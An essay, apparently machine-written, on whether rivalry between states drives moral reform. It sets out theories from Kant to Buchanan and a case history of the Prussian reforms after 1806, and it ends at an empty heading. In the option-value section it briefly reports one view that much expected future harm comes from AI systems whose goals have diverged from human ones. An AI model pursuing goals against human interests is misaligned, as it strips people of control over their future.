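# Interstate competition as a driver of moral and institutional reform

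## The claim that rivalry between states drives reform

Interstate competition is rivalry between states for security, wealth, status or followers, in war or in peace. Major domestic reforms have often followed it closely. In September 1855, after a siege of almost a year, Russia lost the port of Sevastopol to Britain, France and their allies, and it went on to lose the Crimean War. In March 1861 Tsar Alexander II freed more than 23 million serfs, peasants legally tied to an estate and its lord.

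Sequences like this one suggest that states correct grave wrongs at home because they have rivals abroad. Moral reform here means any change in law or practice that ends or reduces a serious wrong such as bondage, torture or legal inequality, whatever the motive. Freeing the serfs counts even if the tsar does it to get a better army. Defensive reform is what rulers do to withstand or catch up with a foreign rival, and much of it, such as buying rifles and building railways, has no moral content. The claim that rivalry drives moral reform is therefore about cases where what a state must do to compete is also what it ought to have done anyway, and the puzzle is why these should occur more often than they would by chance.

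### How rivalry could produce reform

Rivalry could work through four channels, and a single reform may owe something to several of them.

Rivalry can drive reform partly by making rulers need their subjects' cooperation. A state at war, or in fear of war, wants soldiers who will fight, taxpayers who will pay and workers who will produce, and it usually wants more of all this than it can extract by force. People with no stake in the state give it as little as they can, so rulers may offer them rights in return for more effort. In 1794, while leading a Polish uprising against Russia and Prussia, Tadeusz Kościuszko issued the Połaniec Proclamation, which cut some of the serfs' labour duties, granted them personal freedom and gave them some protection against abusive landlords. But a ruler who can easily get soldiers and revenue by coercion has no reason to offer anything, and rivalry may then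 make the coercion worse.

Defeat in war helps reform by weakening its opponents at home. Landowners, officers and clergy who profit from the old order can usually block reform, and in peacetime they can point out that the old order seems to work. A lost war is public evidence that it does not, and it discredits those of them who ran the army. But defeat only removes an obstacle, so somebody at home, perhaps the ruler, must already want the reform.

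Foreign powers can also make equal treatment conditional on reform. In the nineteenth century, Western governments insisted that their own consuls try their nationals abroad wherever they judged the local laws inadequate, a privilege called extraterritoriality. A government that wanted to regain jurisdiction over foreigners had a reason to rewrite its legal codes. This pressure can work even if the foreign powers are unjust themselves and compete little with one another, as long as they are strong enough to set terms.

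The last channel is reputation. When two rivals compete for the good opinion of third parties, such as newly independent governments that have not yet picked a side, every injustice one tolerates gives the other material for propaganda. The United States faced this problem in the Cold War, when it courted Africa and Asia while keeping racial segregation at home. This pressure can work without a military defeat, but only if the audience can choose the other side. The embarrassed government can also take the easier course of improving its publicity without correcting the injustice.

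These mechanisms leave different evidence. If need drives reform, it should come before or during a war and favour the people whose labour or service the state wants, which may leave out women, the old and unpopular minorities. If defeat drives reform, only the losers should reform. Reform under foreign conditions should follow the wording of the demand and slow down once the treaty is signed. Reform to improve a state's reputation should be the kind that foreigners notice.

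### Why it matters for the long-term future

This history bears on an argument about whether humanity's survival is worth securing. The argument uses the idea of option value, which is the worth of keeping a choice open so that later, better-informed people can make it. The idea comes from economics. The article *Option value* describes B. A. Weisbrod's version, in which consumers will pay to preserve a public park that they will probably never visit. Unlike related versions, Weisbrod's requires risk aversion.

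Philosophers have applied the idea of option value to civilization as a whole. Rozendal (2019), in *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, lists three conditions that give an asset high option value: great uncertainty about whether one will need it, a loss that one cannot reverse, and the ability to choose later with more information. Civilization seems to meet the first two, since nobody knows whether its future will be good on balance and extinction is close to irreversible. The conclusion is that the present generation should keep civilization going and leave the verdict to descendants who know more. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, apply this to the decision whether to settle space. Descendants who see that settlement would do harm can refrain from it, but extinction would remove that choice. Later generations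 may also correct wrongs that the present one commits without noticing, as nineteenth-century governments ended a serfdom that their predecessors had thought natural.

That last step needs something to keep correction going. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that later people would have to surpass the present generation in their values, their understanding or their willingness and ability to act on moral grounds, and clear a fairly high bar on all of these, before they gave up settling space. On values, they note that people recoil from many of their ancestors' moral views, and they see no reason for the change to stop now.

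But if fear of rivals was an important cause of the change, moral progress may last only as long as the rivalry does. Brauner and Grosse-Holz come close to conceding this elsewhere in their article, where they ask whether social progress would resume after a global catastrophe. They are not confident that it would, because "we hardly understand the driving factors" behind it.

The main objection to the option value argument is that people in the worst futures are the least likely to use the option. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* argues that the inhabitants of a dystopia would have to reflect carefully and coordinate to end it deliberately, and if they could do that, it would hardly be so dystopian. Lukas Gloor, whom the post quotes at length, thinks that most expected future suffering comes from cases where events pass a point of no return and compassionate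 people never get control.

Rozendal reaches the same result with a two-by-two grid. A future humanity is either able or unable to change course, and either motivated or unmotivated to do so if the outlook is bad. Option value exists only if it is both able and motivated, and in that case the future probably looks good already. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also accept the point. They attribute most expected harm to futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, including AI systems whose goals have diverged from human ones, and such agents would make worse decisions than people would today. Their model used a 90% confidence interval of −0.9 to 0.9, in arbitrary units, for the value of the future, and gave a small positive option value of 0.07. Gloor gives option value a little more weight and thinks it still raises the importance of preventing extinction "quite a bit", partly because descendants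 may learn things that change which risks look worst.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested that sufficiently good civilizations would approach the best path over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) replies with the example of a single immortal dictator, who might learn what is right and not care, or might avoid learning it so as not to have to change.

If rivalry between states does drive reform, some bad futures would reform without the moral motivation that everyone in the exchange assumes they lack. A ruler who fears rival states may free the serfs out of self-interest. Because such futures would improve despite the people in charge, the option would be worth more than the critics allow. This could happen only where rivals still exist, which rules out a future under the immortal dictator.

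Rivalry also makes it harder to use the option of not settling space. Brauner and Grosse-Holz note that without a single authority, a civilization that decided against settlement would need a way to stop any of its members from going ahead alone. Many moral corrections likewise require everybody to stop at once, and competing states are bad at that. So rivalry might push each state to treat its own people better, but it also makes joint restraint harder, and it is not obvious which effect is larger.

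*Beyond Existential Risk* gives an example in which terrorists can build weapons that would kill everyone, and the world's governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering the value of the future by 5% at all later times. If extinction is worth nothing and an unimpaired future is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the world government and 0.95 with it, so the safer choice is worse. These figures are stipulated, and the result depends on the size of the 5% loss, which should include the loss of rivalry between states if that rivalry has been an important source of moral reform.

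### One power or several

Political scientists describe the distribution of power by counting great powers. The Munich Security Conference, an annual forum on security policy, defines a unipolar order as having one great power with no rival, a bipolar order as having two great powers, and a multipolar order as having more than two, usually at least four or five. Scholars disagree about which of these describes the world today.

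A unipolar order differs from a world government because other states keep their own laws and armies and can still fight, though no combination of them can balance the leading power, or hegemon. Monteiro (2011), in *Unrest Assured*, argues that such a world is not peaceful. Minor powers that refuse to accommodate the hegemon cannot find a great power to sponsor them, so they try to change the status quo by themselves, which tends to bring them into conflict with the hegemon.

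When one state pulls far ahead, the pressure to reform therefore continues, but it falls mainly on weaker states. They still need soldiers, lose wars and have to meet conditions set by stronger states. The hegemon can lose a distant war without much danger to its order at home. Nobody can withhold equal status from it, and third parties who dislike its conduct have no comparable patron to turn to. William MacAskill remarks in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a truly hegemonic country would lose a historically important source of pressure to change. Under a world government, there would be no foreign state left to apply pressure.

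### Five tests for the evidence

Russia freed its serfs after Sevastopol fell, but that does not show that the defeat caused the reform. Five questions help to tell whether one event caused another or only came before it, and they apply to every case, whatever the type of evidence.

The weakest test of the claim, and the easiest to pass, is whether the reform came after the pressure. If a draft of the law predates the war, that is evidence that the idea did not come from rivalry, but defeat may still have allowed the law to pass. A long gap between pressure and reform also weakens the case, because something else may have caused the reform. Russia's emancipation edict, for example, came five and a half years after the loss of Sevastopol.

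One test of the claim is whether the people who decided on a reform gave pressure from rival states as their reason. Minutes, private letters and instructions to officials are better evidence of this than preambles and speeches. A ruler who wants reform for other reasons has a strong incentive to frighten the nobility with talk of foreign armies, and one who does fear those armies may prefer to talk about justice.

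One test of the claim is whether similar states reformed without pressure from rivals. Austria abolished serfdom in its share of partitioned Poland in 1848, after revolutions had swept across Europe. The immediate pressure came from below, and no foreign army had just beaten Austria. Fear of their own subjects can therefore push rulers to reform, as fear of foreigners can, and a historian who studies only defeated states will miss this. Clean comparisons are scarce, however, because very few states have had no rivals and states copy each other. A state under no pressure may be borrowing a reform that another state's war produced.

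A change in law may not change practice. Kościuszko's proclamation met strong resistance from nobles who did not want to lose control of unpaid labour, and serfs gained little from legal freedom if their lord ignored it. The gap between law and practice is likely to be widest where a government reforms to satisfy outsiders, because foreign diplomats read codes and constitutions but seldom visit villages.

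One test is whether a reform outlasted the pressure that produced it. The Polish uprising collapsed before the end of 1794, and serfdom in the Polish lands lasted into the next century. This test matters most for the option value argument. If reforms lapse once the threat has passed, a world without rivals would risk losing the gains from earlier rivalries as well as any still to come. If reforms last, because freed people defend their freedom and are hard to force back into bondage, the end of rivalry would prevent only the corrections that nobody has made yet. That loss could still be large, since no generation knows which of its own practices its successors would want to correct.

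## Theory: what competition between societies selects for

The argument that rivalry pushes states to treat their people better is older than most of the reforms it might explain. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Immanuel Kant started from a trait of individuals that he called "unsocial sociability". People seek company, yet each wants everything to go their own way and expects the others to resist. Kant argued that this friction, though unpleasant, gets people out of their laziness and makes them compete for rank, so they develop talents that would have stayed dormant in a life of contented shepherds. He compared them to trees in a forest, which grow straight because each has to reach past its neighbours for light, while a tree standing alone grows crooked.

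The same friction between states acts on their governments. Kant thought that no state of the time could neglect its people's culture without losing influence among the others. If a ruler stopped citizens from pursuing their own welfare in their own way, trade would suffer, and the state's power abroad would then weaken. A ruler who understood this would lift the restrictions one after another and eventually allow general religious freedom. The ruler needs only self-interest and a fairly good grasp of cause and effect.

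Kant was critical of rivalry itself. He complained that rulers had no money left for public education because they had committed all of it to future wars, and he expected no moral order while states wasted their strength on expansion. He hoped war would eventually exhaust states into joining a league with a common power over them. But in the same essay he saw a danger, even within such a league, "that the vitality of mankind may fall asleep", and he wanted the league to preserve some balance of action and counteraction among its members.

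Kant mostly asserted the steps in this argument. A state's strength may not depend on how well it treats its people, good practices may not spread from strong states to others, and those who profit from bad practices may not give them up when the state needs them to.

### Who does the fighting

Whether a state gains strength by treating its people well depends partly on its weapons, as the sociologist Stanislav Andreski argued in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). According to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), a blog essay on the book, he thought that military organization shapes society mainly by determining who can use violence. The key measure is the military participation ratio, roughly the share of the population that bears arms. When a state needs masses of ordinary men with cheap weapons, the ratio is high and those men can demand something in return. Kościuszko's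 offer to the Polish serfs in 1794 fits this pattern. When a state needs a few costly specialists, the ratio is low and the specialists can live off everybody else. Military competition can therefore reduce inequality in one society and increase it in another.

*The economics of social stratification in premodern societies* (Rowthorn, Guzmán and Rodríguez-Sickert, 2011) models the second situation mathematically. Rival societies divide a region's land according to their military power. In a stratified society, hereditary warriors do all the fighting, with weapons that only they can handle, and hereditary peasants grow the food. The participation ratio here is the number of warriors divided by the number of peasants. When it costs more to train and equip a warrior's child, warriors have fewer children until income per warrior rises enough to pay for replacements. The ratio falls and the gap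 between the classes widens, which agrees with the historical evidence Andreski collected.

In this model, treating peasants better does not strengthen the army. If peasants win a larger share of the crop, their numbers grow and the warrior class shrinks, so the society can hold less land. The peasants do not stay richer either, because population growth cancels the gain. The model leaves out the freedom that emancipation would give them.

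Andreski also thought that conquest was the most common origin of class societies. In Ankole, in East Africa, for example, competition between the pastoralist Hima and the farming Iru led to the Hima conquering the Iru, making them pay tribute and allowing them no political rights.

Mass service does not guarantee rights either. Yagil Levy, who studies the exchange of military sacrifice for civic rewards, argues that earlier work neglected how much these rewards vary. Levy calls the missing variable convertibility, a group's ability to turn the power it gets from military service into civilian goods, above all access to rights. Andreski was more pessimistic, arguing that large armed forces promote hierarchy, that wars extend state control over economic life, and that nineteenth-century liberalism could not have thrived without the long peace. Andreski also doubted that the United States would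 keep its liberal traditions if it achieved world hegemony.

### Selection between groups

If a practice makes a society stronger, it could spread because societies that have it conquer or absorb others, or because others copy it. This process is called cultural group selection. The difficulty is that a practice can help the group but harm the individuals who follow it. A landlord who frees serfs while the neighbours keep theirs may lose income, even if freeing all serfs would make the country stronger.

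The Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised, separates the two effects. *Cultural group selection for group-enthusiast physicists* derives the form that matters here, which in simplified notation is:

w̄ Δp̄ = Cov(W, P) + E[Cov(w, p)]

On the left, Δp̄ is the change in the share of the whole population that holds some norm, and w̄ is average success, where a person's success is the number of people to whom they pass on their ways. Cov is covariance, which measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. In the between-group term, W is a group's average success and P is the share of its members who hold the norm, so the term is positive if groups with a larger share of holders do better. In the within-group term, w is an individual's success, and p is 1 if that person holds the norm and 0 otherwise. E averages the within-group covariance over all groups. If the norm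 is costly to its holders, they do worse than others in their group, and this term is negative.

Suppose that 80 of the 100 people in one group, and 20 of the 100 in another, follow a norm of turning out to defend the group. Each person's success is 1 plus half the share of defenders in their group, minus 0.1 for those who defend. Average success is then 1.32 in the first group and 1.08 in the second. The between-group term is 0.036 and the within-group term is −0.016, so their sum is positive and the norm spreads. Its share of the whole population rises from 50% to 51.7%, although it falls from 80% to 78.8% in the first group and from 20% to 18.5% in the second.

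If both groups had started with 50 defenders, the between-group term would have been zero and the norm would have declined. Selection between groups therefore needs lasting differences between them, which migration and imitation tend to erode. Enforcement also helps, because if a law makes everyone in a group follow the norm, nobody inside can gain by ignoring it and the within-group term drops to zero. That is one reason to expect serfdom to end by decree rather than landlord by landlord. Richerson, Baldini and colleagues (2016) put great weight on such rules. They argue that if inherited institutions that limit individual deviance are what organize human cooperation, it is unclear whether any existing alternative to cultural group selection can fully explain that cooperation.

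The equation is bookkeeping, and people disagree about how to use it. *Doing cultural evolution right* notes that some people object to the split into two levels, and describes a further component for changes as a trait passes between generations. The bigger problem for moral reform is that the norm can be anything that helps a group against other groups. A custom of enslaving captives would fit as well as one of caring for the wounded, if the groups that practise it grow at the expense of the rest.

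### Why elites give way

Rulers may block a practice even when it would strengthen the state. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, trace this to a "political replacement effect". New technologies and institutions create turbulence and enrich competing groups, so a ruler who allows them is more likely to lose power, and no one can credibly promise to compensate the ruler afterwards.

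In their model, the ruler takes a fixed share of output as tax. Reform costs nothing and multiplies output by α > 1. The ruler stays in power with probability S₁ after a reform and S₀ without one, and reforms if αS₁ is at least as large as S₀. If a reform would raise output by 20% but cut the ruler's chance of staying in power from 0.9 to 0.7, αS₁ is 0.84, which is less than 0.9, so the ruler blocks it.

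Rulers are most likely to block change when they are moderately secure. A ruler with no advantage over challengers must deliver growth to stay in power, and one whom nobody can remove has nothing to fear from growth. Rulers in between may have a position worth protecting and a real chance of losing it. They are more likely to block change if they draw large rents from the old order, such as rents from unfree labour.

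Acemoglu and Robinson add a foreign country that may invade, in which case the ruler loses everything. A richer state is harder to invade, so reform improves the ruler's chance of escaping invasion while still weakening the ruler's position at home. The ruler multiplies each side of the comparison by the chance of escaping invasion. If the threat is serious enough that even a reformed state might fall, that chance rises in proportion to output, and the condition becomes α²S₁ ≥ S₀. With the same figures as before, the left side is 1.44 × 0.7, or about 1.01. This exceeds 0.9, so the ruler who blocked the reform when there was no threat adopts it under threat.

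Acemoglu and Robinson read several nineteenth-century cases in this way, though they call such interpretations "necessarily speculative" and ask for proper statistical tests. They also define reform broadly, as anything that raises output, from a railway to a legal system, so a moral reform counts only if freedom raises output. They assume the ruler's share of output stays constant, whereas emancipation usually cuts landowners' share.

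### A worked example

A simpler calculation, with invented figures and no domestic challengers, can include that cut. Under bonded labour, output is 1.0 and the elite keeps 50%, or 0.50. Under free labour, output is 1.4, because people work better for themselves, but the elite can keep only 30%, or 0.42. If the regime falls to a foreign rival, the elite gets nothing.

| Situation | Elite expects under bondage | Elite expects under freedom | Choice |
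|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign rival | 0.50 | 0.42 | Keeps bondage |
| Rival; free people defend the state better | 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 | 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.378 | Emancipates |
| Rival; the army depends on tied peasants | 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.168 | Keeps bondage |

In the first row, the elite keeps bondage because it gains 0.08 from it, although the workers would gain 0.48 if it ended. The workers could buy their freedom and still be much better off. The deal fails because, as Acemoglu and Robinson point out, the elite has no guarantee that the workers would keep paying once they were free.

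In the second row, the regime survives with probability 0.5 under bondage and 0.9 under freedom, so the elite ends bondage even though its values have not changed. In the third row, the regime's cavalry lives off peasants who would leave if they could, as was roughly the case in Muscovy when it tightened serfdom. Freeing them would dissolve the army, so rivalry gives the elite a stronger reason to keep bondage than it had in peace.

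In the table, the elite emancipates if freedom multiplies the regime's chance of survival by more than 0.50/0.42, or about 1.19. So the size of the threat matters less than the proportion by which freedom improves that chance. The elite keeps bondage when the threat is mild and the regime survives with probability 0.9 under bondage and 1 under freedom, and also when the regime's position is nearly hopeless and the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.11.

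The result also depends on who chooses. If a conqueror would let landowners keep their estates, the landowners compare 0.50 with 0.42 as though no rival existed, and only the ruler has a reason to reform. One should therefore expect monarchs to be more willing to reform than their nobles, even when both fear the same army.

### Selection for power alone

*Theory of International Politics* (1979), by the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, is the standard account of how rivalry shapes states. States must look after themselves because no higher authority protects them. Those that do it badly suffer, and the rest copy whatever seems to work for the most successful, especially in weapons and military methods, so states grow more alike. Waltz was not trying to explain moral improvement, and this process favours decent treatment of subjects only when it gives a state an advantage.

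The spread of farming is the most troubling example. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi attributes it to territorial competition. Farming produced more food per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers were more numerous and tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to migrate, die or take up farming, until nearly everybody was a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced. Jared Diamond called the transition the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi argues that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it, and most people probably would not have chosen it if they could.

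Farming societies outcompeted foragers because farming fed more people on the same land, even though those people ate worse. This is strong evidence against the idea that competition favours good lives in general. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that competition drives reform, because a state that needs willing soldiers and skilled workers cannot get them just by having more people.

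Selection may be weak at present. Assadi observes that countries seem able to keep disadvantageous practices for a long time, such as restricting nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. Technology also changes too fast for competition to select the institutions that suit each stage. Assadi concludes that choice and imitation shape the modern world more than selection does, though this may not last. If so, the elimination of badly governed states cannot explain much of modern moral reform either. Imitation would have to explain it instead, but a government can copy a rival's artillery without copying its laws.

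Governments do not reliably imitate successful rivals. In *The Emerging Competitive Paradigm*, a study for the research organization RAND, Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent (2024) argue that states succeed by meeting the particular demands of their era, and that most great powers fail to adapt when those demands change. Imperial Spain, the Ottoman and Austro-Hungarian empires and the Soviet Union all fell behind for this reason. Mazarr and colleagues adopt the historian Arnold Toynbee's idea that societies advance by responding to outside challenges, but add that a country must already have the qualities to respond.

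Still, those qualities are more encouraging than Waltz's theory or the farming example would suggest. Mazarr and colleagues find that shared opportunity, effective institutions, diversity and pluralism go with competitive success in almost any era, alongside national ambition and an active state. They describe their analysis as a subjective judgement based on research, and starting from other cases might produce a different list. If they are right, though, the qualities that make a state strong overlap with those that make it just more often than chance would predict.

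### Threat, safety and resistance at home

These theories concern what rulers and groups gain, not how fear affects people's moral attitudes. *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, argues that fear narrows moral concern. In their account, humans evolved a flexible moral psychology. Concern contracts towards the in-group when people detect danger from outsiders, such as attack, infection or competition for scarce resources, and it can expand when the signs of danger are gone. Concern for strangers therefore tends to flourish in societies that are safe and fairly prosperous. On this view, rivalry between societies should make moral reform harder, and the largest expansions of concern should come when threats are low.

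The two views can be combined. A threatened government may extend rights to those it counts as its own people and become harsher to those it associates with the enemy. The same country could then emancipate its peasants and persecute minorities in the same decade. Buchanan and Powell's theory does, however, rule out any general tendency for danger to make people more humane.

Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology*, is more optimistic about human psychology, which he thinks sets no meaningful limit on moral progress. He argues that social change is biased towards improvement because cultural evolution filters what each generation passes on and institutions preserve the gains. The drivers he identifies are new insights, technology, social movements and growing group size. As societies grow, for instance, they admit more people to the benefits of cooperation on fairer terms. One of his chapters takes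 its title from Kant's "unsocial sociability", but foreign rivalry is not among his main drivers, so on his account a world with one dominant power could in principle go on improving.

Buchanan, in *The Perpetual Struggle* (2022), locates the competition inside societies. Some people try to establish or keep control over others, who resist, and each side adopts new strategies in response. Both sides need allies and use moral ideas to recruit them. Early humans probably banded together to suppress domineering individuals, as foragers do today. In larger societies, coalitions of hierarchs face coalitions of resisters, and each tries to justify itself and break up the other. Buchanan thinks that the divine right of kings, natural rights and the rule of law all developed as ways to gain an advantage in this contest. From the late seventeenth century, the European view that rulers owed their authority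 to God or birth gave way to the view that it depended on their providing peace, protecting rights and promoting the general welfare.

In Buchanan's account, selection acts on moral strategies, which can pass from one society to another. The account therefore does not assume that groups stay distinct over time or that selection works on the traits of whole groups, two assumptions that critics of cultural group selection reject. It also has a different implication for a world without rival states, because subjects there could still resist their rulers. But rulers learn too, and the account does not guarantee that resisters win. A foreign rival may matter mainly because it divides or distracts the ruling coalition, or makes the coalition need the people it rules.

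In *What helped the voiceless?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, Mauricio Baker (2020) weighed these influences against one another. Baker, who does not claim to be a professional historian, compared the abolition of slavery and the extension of the vote, with shorter studies of climate policy and genetic engineering. In the resulting model, profitable exploitation, the costs of inclusion and exclusive values push towards shutting a group out. The group's capacity to resist, alliances with parts of the elite, pressure between societies and inclusive values push towards letting it in. Baker concludes that several of the other motives each mattered about as much as inclusive values, or more, and suspects that values often changed after other causes had brought about the reform.

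Foreign pressure took several forms in this history. Rulers in central and eastern Europe ended serfdom because they thought it weakened their armies. Britain pressed other countries to abolish their slave trades, with support from British planters who wanted to hurt their competitors. Spain abolished slavery in Cuba partly because the Cuban struggle for independence, a war within the empire, had made slavery a military liability. Baker, however, attributes the extension of the vote mainly to the threat of revolution at home, and thinks foreign danger mattered mainly where elites wanted military support from the people they enfranchised.

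## Case history: Prussia after the defeat of 1806

On 14 October 1806 Napoleon's armies beat the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt, and the Prussian army fell apart. Under the Peace of Tilsit in July 1807, Prussia lost nearly half its territory. French troops occupied the country for several years, and France demanded an indemnity although the Prussian treasury was already bankrupt. Prussia had become a great power through its army, so these losses nearly ended it as a serious state. King Frederick William III, a cautious man who disliked change, now turned to men whose advice he had mostly declined.

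Baron Karl vom Stein led the government from October 1807 until Napoleon forced his dismissal late in 1808. Karl August von Hardenberg became chief minister in 1810 and stayed until he died in 1822. Gerhard von Scharnhorst, a Hanoverian officer who had joined the Prussian service in 1801, led the reform of the army. *The Prussian Reformers and their Impact on German History* (Schulze 1999) describes a body of university-trained officials who gathered in East Prussia after the defeat and ran much of the reconstruction. According to Soefje, in *Prussian Reformist Sentiment Before 1806*, the defeat also removed many opponents of reform from the army and let prominent reformers rise in their place.

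### The October Edict and its reasons

Deutschlandmuseum's *Reform, Prussian-style* explains that peasants on Prussia's great estates east of the Elbe owed their lord labour, answered to his court and needed his permission to marry. The crown had strengthened the nobles' control over peasants in the seventeenth century, and the nobles gave up political powers in return. The edict of 9 October 1807 ended serfdom in stages. From that day nobody could become a serf by birth, marriage or contract. Peasants with hereditary rights to their farms became free at once, and all others on 11 November 1810. The edict also allowed nobles, townspeople and peasants to buy one another's land and take up one another's occupations.

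*The Prussian “October Edict” of 1807*, in the online collection German History in Documents and Images, includes the king's justification. He mentions the demands of justice once, alongside sound economic policy, and his other reasons are economic. He argues that the state cannot afford to help each impoverished subject, so it must remove whatever stops people from helping themselves. In his view, limits on who may own land lower its price and the owner's credit, and serfdom lowers the value of labour that the country needs to bring its fields back into cultivation. A later clause lets the holders of entailed estates mortgage them to repair war damage. The king does not mention the army or the need to resist France.

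The preamble had to reassure landowners, but the reformers were franker among themselves. In a memorandum of September 1807, Hardenberg told the king that "there can be no independence without power" and that Prussia would fall prey to its neighbours if it did not recover its strength. His associate Karl von Altenstein wrote that a state's internal constitution depends largely on the role it intends to play abroad. Simms quotes both in *Reform in Britain and Prussia, 1797-1815* and concludes that foreign policy drove the attack on domestic inequality and that fear of revolution at home was a minor factor. Hardenberg was writing for a king who had just lost half his kingdom, so he had good reason to present his programme as a way to win it back. Altenstein's remark is better evidence because he was writing to Hardenberg, whom he did not need to persuade.

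The reformers wanted more than power. In *On the Reorganization of the Prussian State*, Hardenberg called for an end to the legal subjection of the peasantry and for a national representative body, and summed up the aim as democratic principles under a monarchical government. The encyclopedia entry *Hardenberg, Karl August von* quotes his hope for a revolution that would ennoble mankind, made from above by a wise government. He evidently believed that the same laws would both strengthen the state and ennoble mankind.

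The reformers also had a rival's example to envy. Napoleon had created a model kingdom, Westphalia, in north-western Germany, partly from land he took from Prussia. In September 1807 a Prussian finance official named Stägemann wrote to his wife that Westphalia had abolished the privileges of the nobility, and added, "That's not bad." Schulze, who cites the letter, says the reformers knew they faced strong competition from such states.

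### Towns, soldiers and Jews

The need for money helped motivate the civil reforms. The town ordinance of November 1808 let property-owning residents elect councils to run their towns. Schulze attributes the haste of this reform to the state's inability to pay for its guardianship of the towns. In 1810 the government opened the trades to anyone who bought a licence, which ended the guilds' control of them. German History in Documents and Images' *Prussian Law on Freedom of Trade*, which gives the fuller law of 1811, attributes the reform to an urgent need for tax revenue, though the reform also met a long-standing demand of liberal economists.

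New army rules restricted flogging in 1808. French generals could let their troops forage without guards because citizen soldiers seldom deserted, and Prussian reformers believed that men with a stake in the state would fight better than men who feared the whip. Soefje describes milder discipline and the opening of the officer corps to commoners as steps towards a national army. The king and many nobles disliked the idea, because commoners who fought as noblemen did might claim noblemen's rights. Even the defeat at Jena did not change their minds. In Soefje's account, the state gave way when the peace settlement cut its manpower so drastically that it had to draw on the whole nation. In 1814 it made military service a general duty of men, which was hardly a moral reform in itself but ended the exemption that Prussian law had given to educated officials.

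Prussia's edict of March 1812 offered Jews a large measure of civil equality in exchange for service. To qualify, they had to take fixed surnames, use German or another living language in business, and accept the duties of other citizens, including conscription. The edict covered only families that had held royal protection before 1772. According to German History in Documents and Images' *Edict Concerning the Civil Status of the Jews in the Prussian State*, this excluded the many Jews who had come under Prussian rule through the partitions of Poland.

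### What was under way before Jena

Several of these measures had been under discussion before the defeat. The October Edict appeared within days of Stein's taking office, so officials must have drafted it earlier. It states that the peasants on the royal domains were already free, and the king had said in 1798 that he wished to see serfdom end throughout the kingdom. Hermann von Boyen, then a lieutenant and later war minister, called in 1795 for an end to corporal punishment in the army. Soefje argues that Prussian officers had discussed every military reform of 1807–1813 before Jena. The king approved a modern General Staff in November 1803 but French-style divisions only in 1806, when the army was already on the march.

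Most of what the king adopted early, however, threatened nobody's privileges. He could free the peasants on his own land without asking the nobility, but the nobles' peasants remained bound until 1807. The proposal for a national army, which did threaten the nobles, made no progress. Until the defeat at Jena, its opponents could reasonably argue that the old methods worked, since by Soefje's reckoning Prussian troops had used them to win almost every major engagement against the French in the 1790s. Simms sees a similar break in civil affairs, where the debate before 1806 was about tidying up the executive and gradually rationalizing society, and demands for total renewal came only after the collapse.

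Prussia was also under foreign pressure before 1806. Its officers were studying how France won its wars, and Simms dates the first serious plans for a thorough reform to the aftermath of the campaigns of 1792–3. Other influences had nothing to do with war. The officials had read Enlightenment philosophers, and most had welcomed the French Revolution while thinking that Prussia did not need one. Kopsidis and Bromley (2021), in *Explaining German Economic Modernization*, add that serfdom in its strictest form had mostly faded in Prussia during the eighteenth century. The defeat is therefore a good explanation of when the reforms came and why they reached private estates, but not of where the ideas came from.

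### Who paid, and what lapsed

The October Edict freed peasants from serfdom but did not settle who owned their farms. It also let lords merge holdings that peasants did not hold by hereditary right, once serfdom had ended on the estate and the authorities agreed. In 1811 the government set terms for peasants to become owners. Under the edict, published in German History in Documents and Images as *The Prussian Regulation Edict of 1811*, a hereditary tenant normally ceded one third of the land to the lord and any other tenant one half, although the two sides could agree on payment in money or grain instead. The peasant would then owe the lord almost no labour, but the lord would no longer repair the peasant's buildings, help after a disaster or cover taxes the peasant could not pay.

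The reasoning behind the one third was that the state had first claim on the farm through its taxes, and that if the lord's dues took more than a third of the yield, the peasants could not both feed themselves and pay the treasury. A government that needs revenue therefore has reason to defend peasants against their lords, but only enough to keep them fed and paying taxes.

By 1816 Napoleon was on Saint Helena and the nobles had regained their influence. That May, a declaration excluded smaller holdings from the 1811 edict. *The Prussian Declaration of 1816, modifying the Regulation Edict of 1811*, from German History in Documents and Images, attributes this to aristocratic pressure. A farm now qualified only if it could support a family, was on the tax rolls as a peasant farm and had been one at a fixed date, 1763 in Brandenburg. Families who worked their plots without draught animals usually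 did not qualify, and lords could still demand labour from them or absorb their land. Most medium-sized and large peasant farms eventually became freeholds, some only through laws passed after the revolution of 1848. Edwards (2021), in *Can Institutional Transplants Work*, estimates that it took until about 1850 for former serfs to be free of forced labour, own their land and escape the lord's court. Schulze reports that critical historians also blame the reforms for turning the old aristocracy into agrarian capitalists who, together with state officials, held down liberal and democratic movements.

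Political rights fared worse. In May 1815, with Napoleon back in Paris, Frederick William promised his subjects a representative body and a written constitution. He had granted neither when he died in 1840, and Prussia got a constitution only after the revolution of 1848. In 1822 he barred Jews from the university posts that the edict of 1812 had opened to them, and the government did not extend that edict to most of the provinces Prussia gained in 1815. General conscription, which the nobles had feared would lead to equal rights, stayed in force, but men served without gaining the vote, an example of what Levy would call low convertibility. Personal serfdom remained abolished, and the trades stayed open. The king kept the laws that produced revenue and soldiers, and he withdrew or withheld what would have limited his own power or offended conservatives.

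### Where France imposed the reforms

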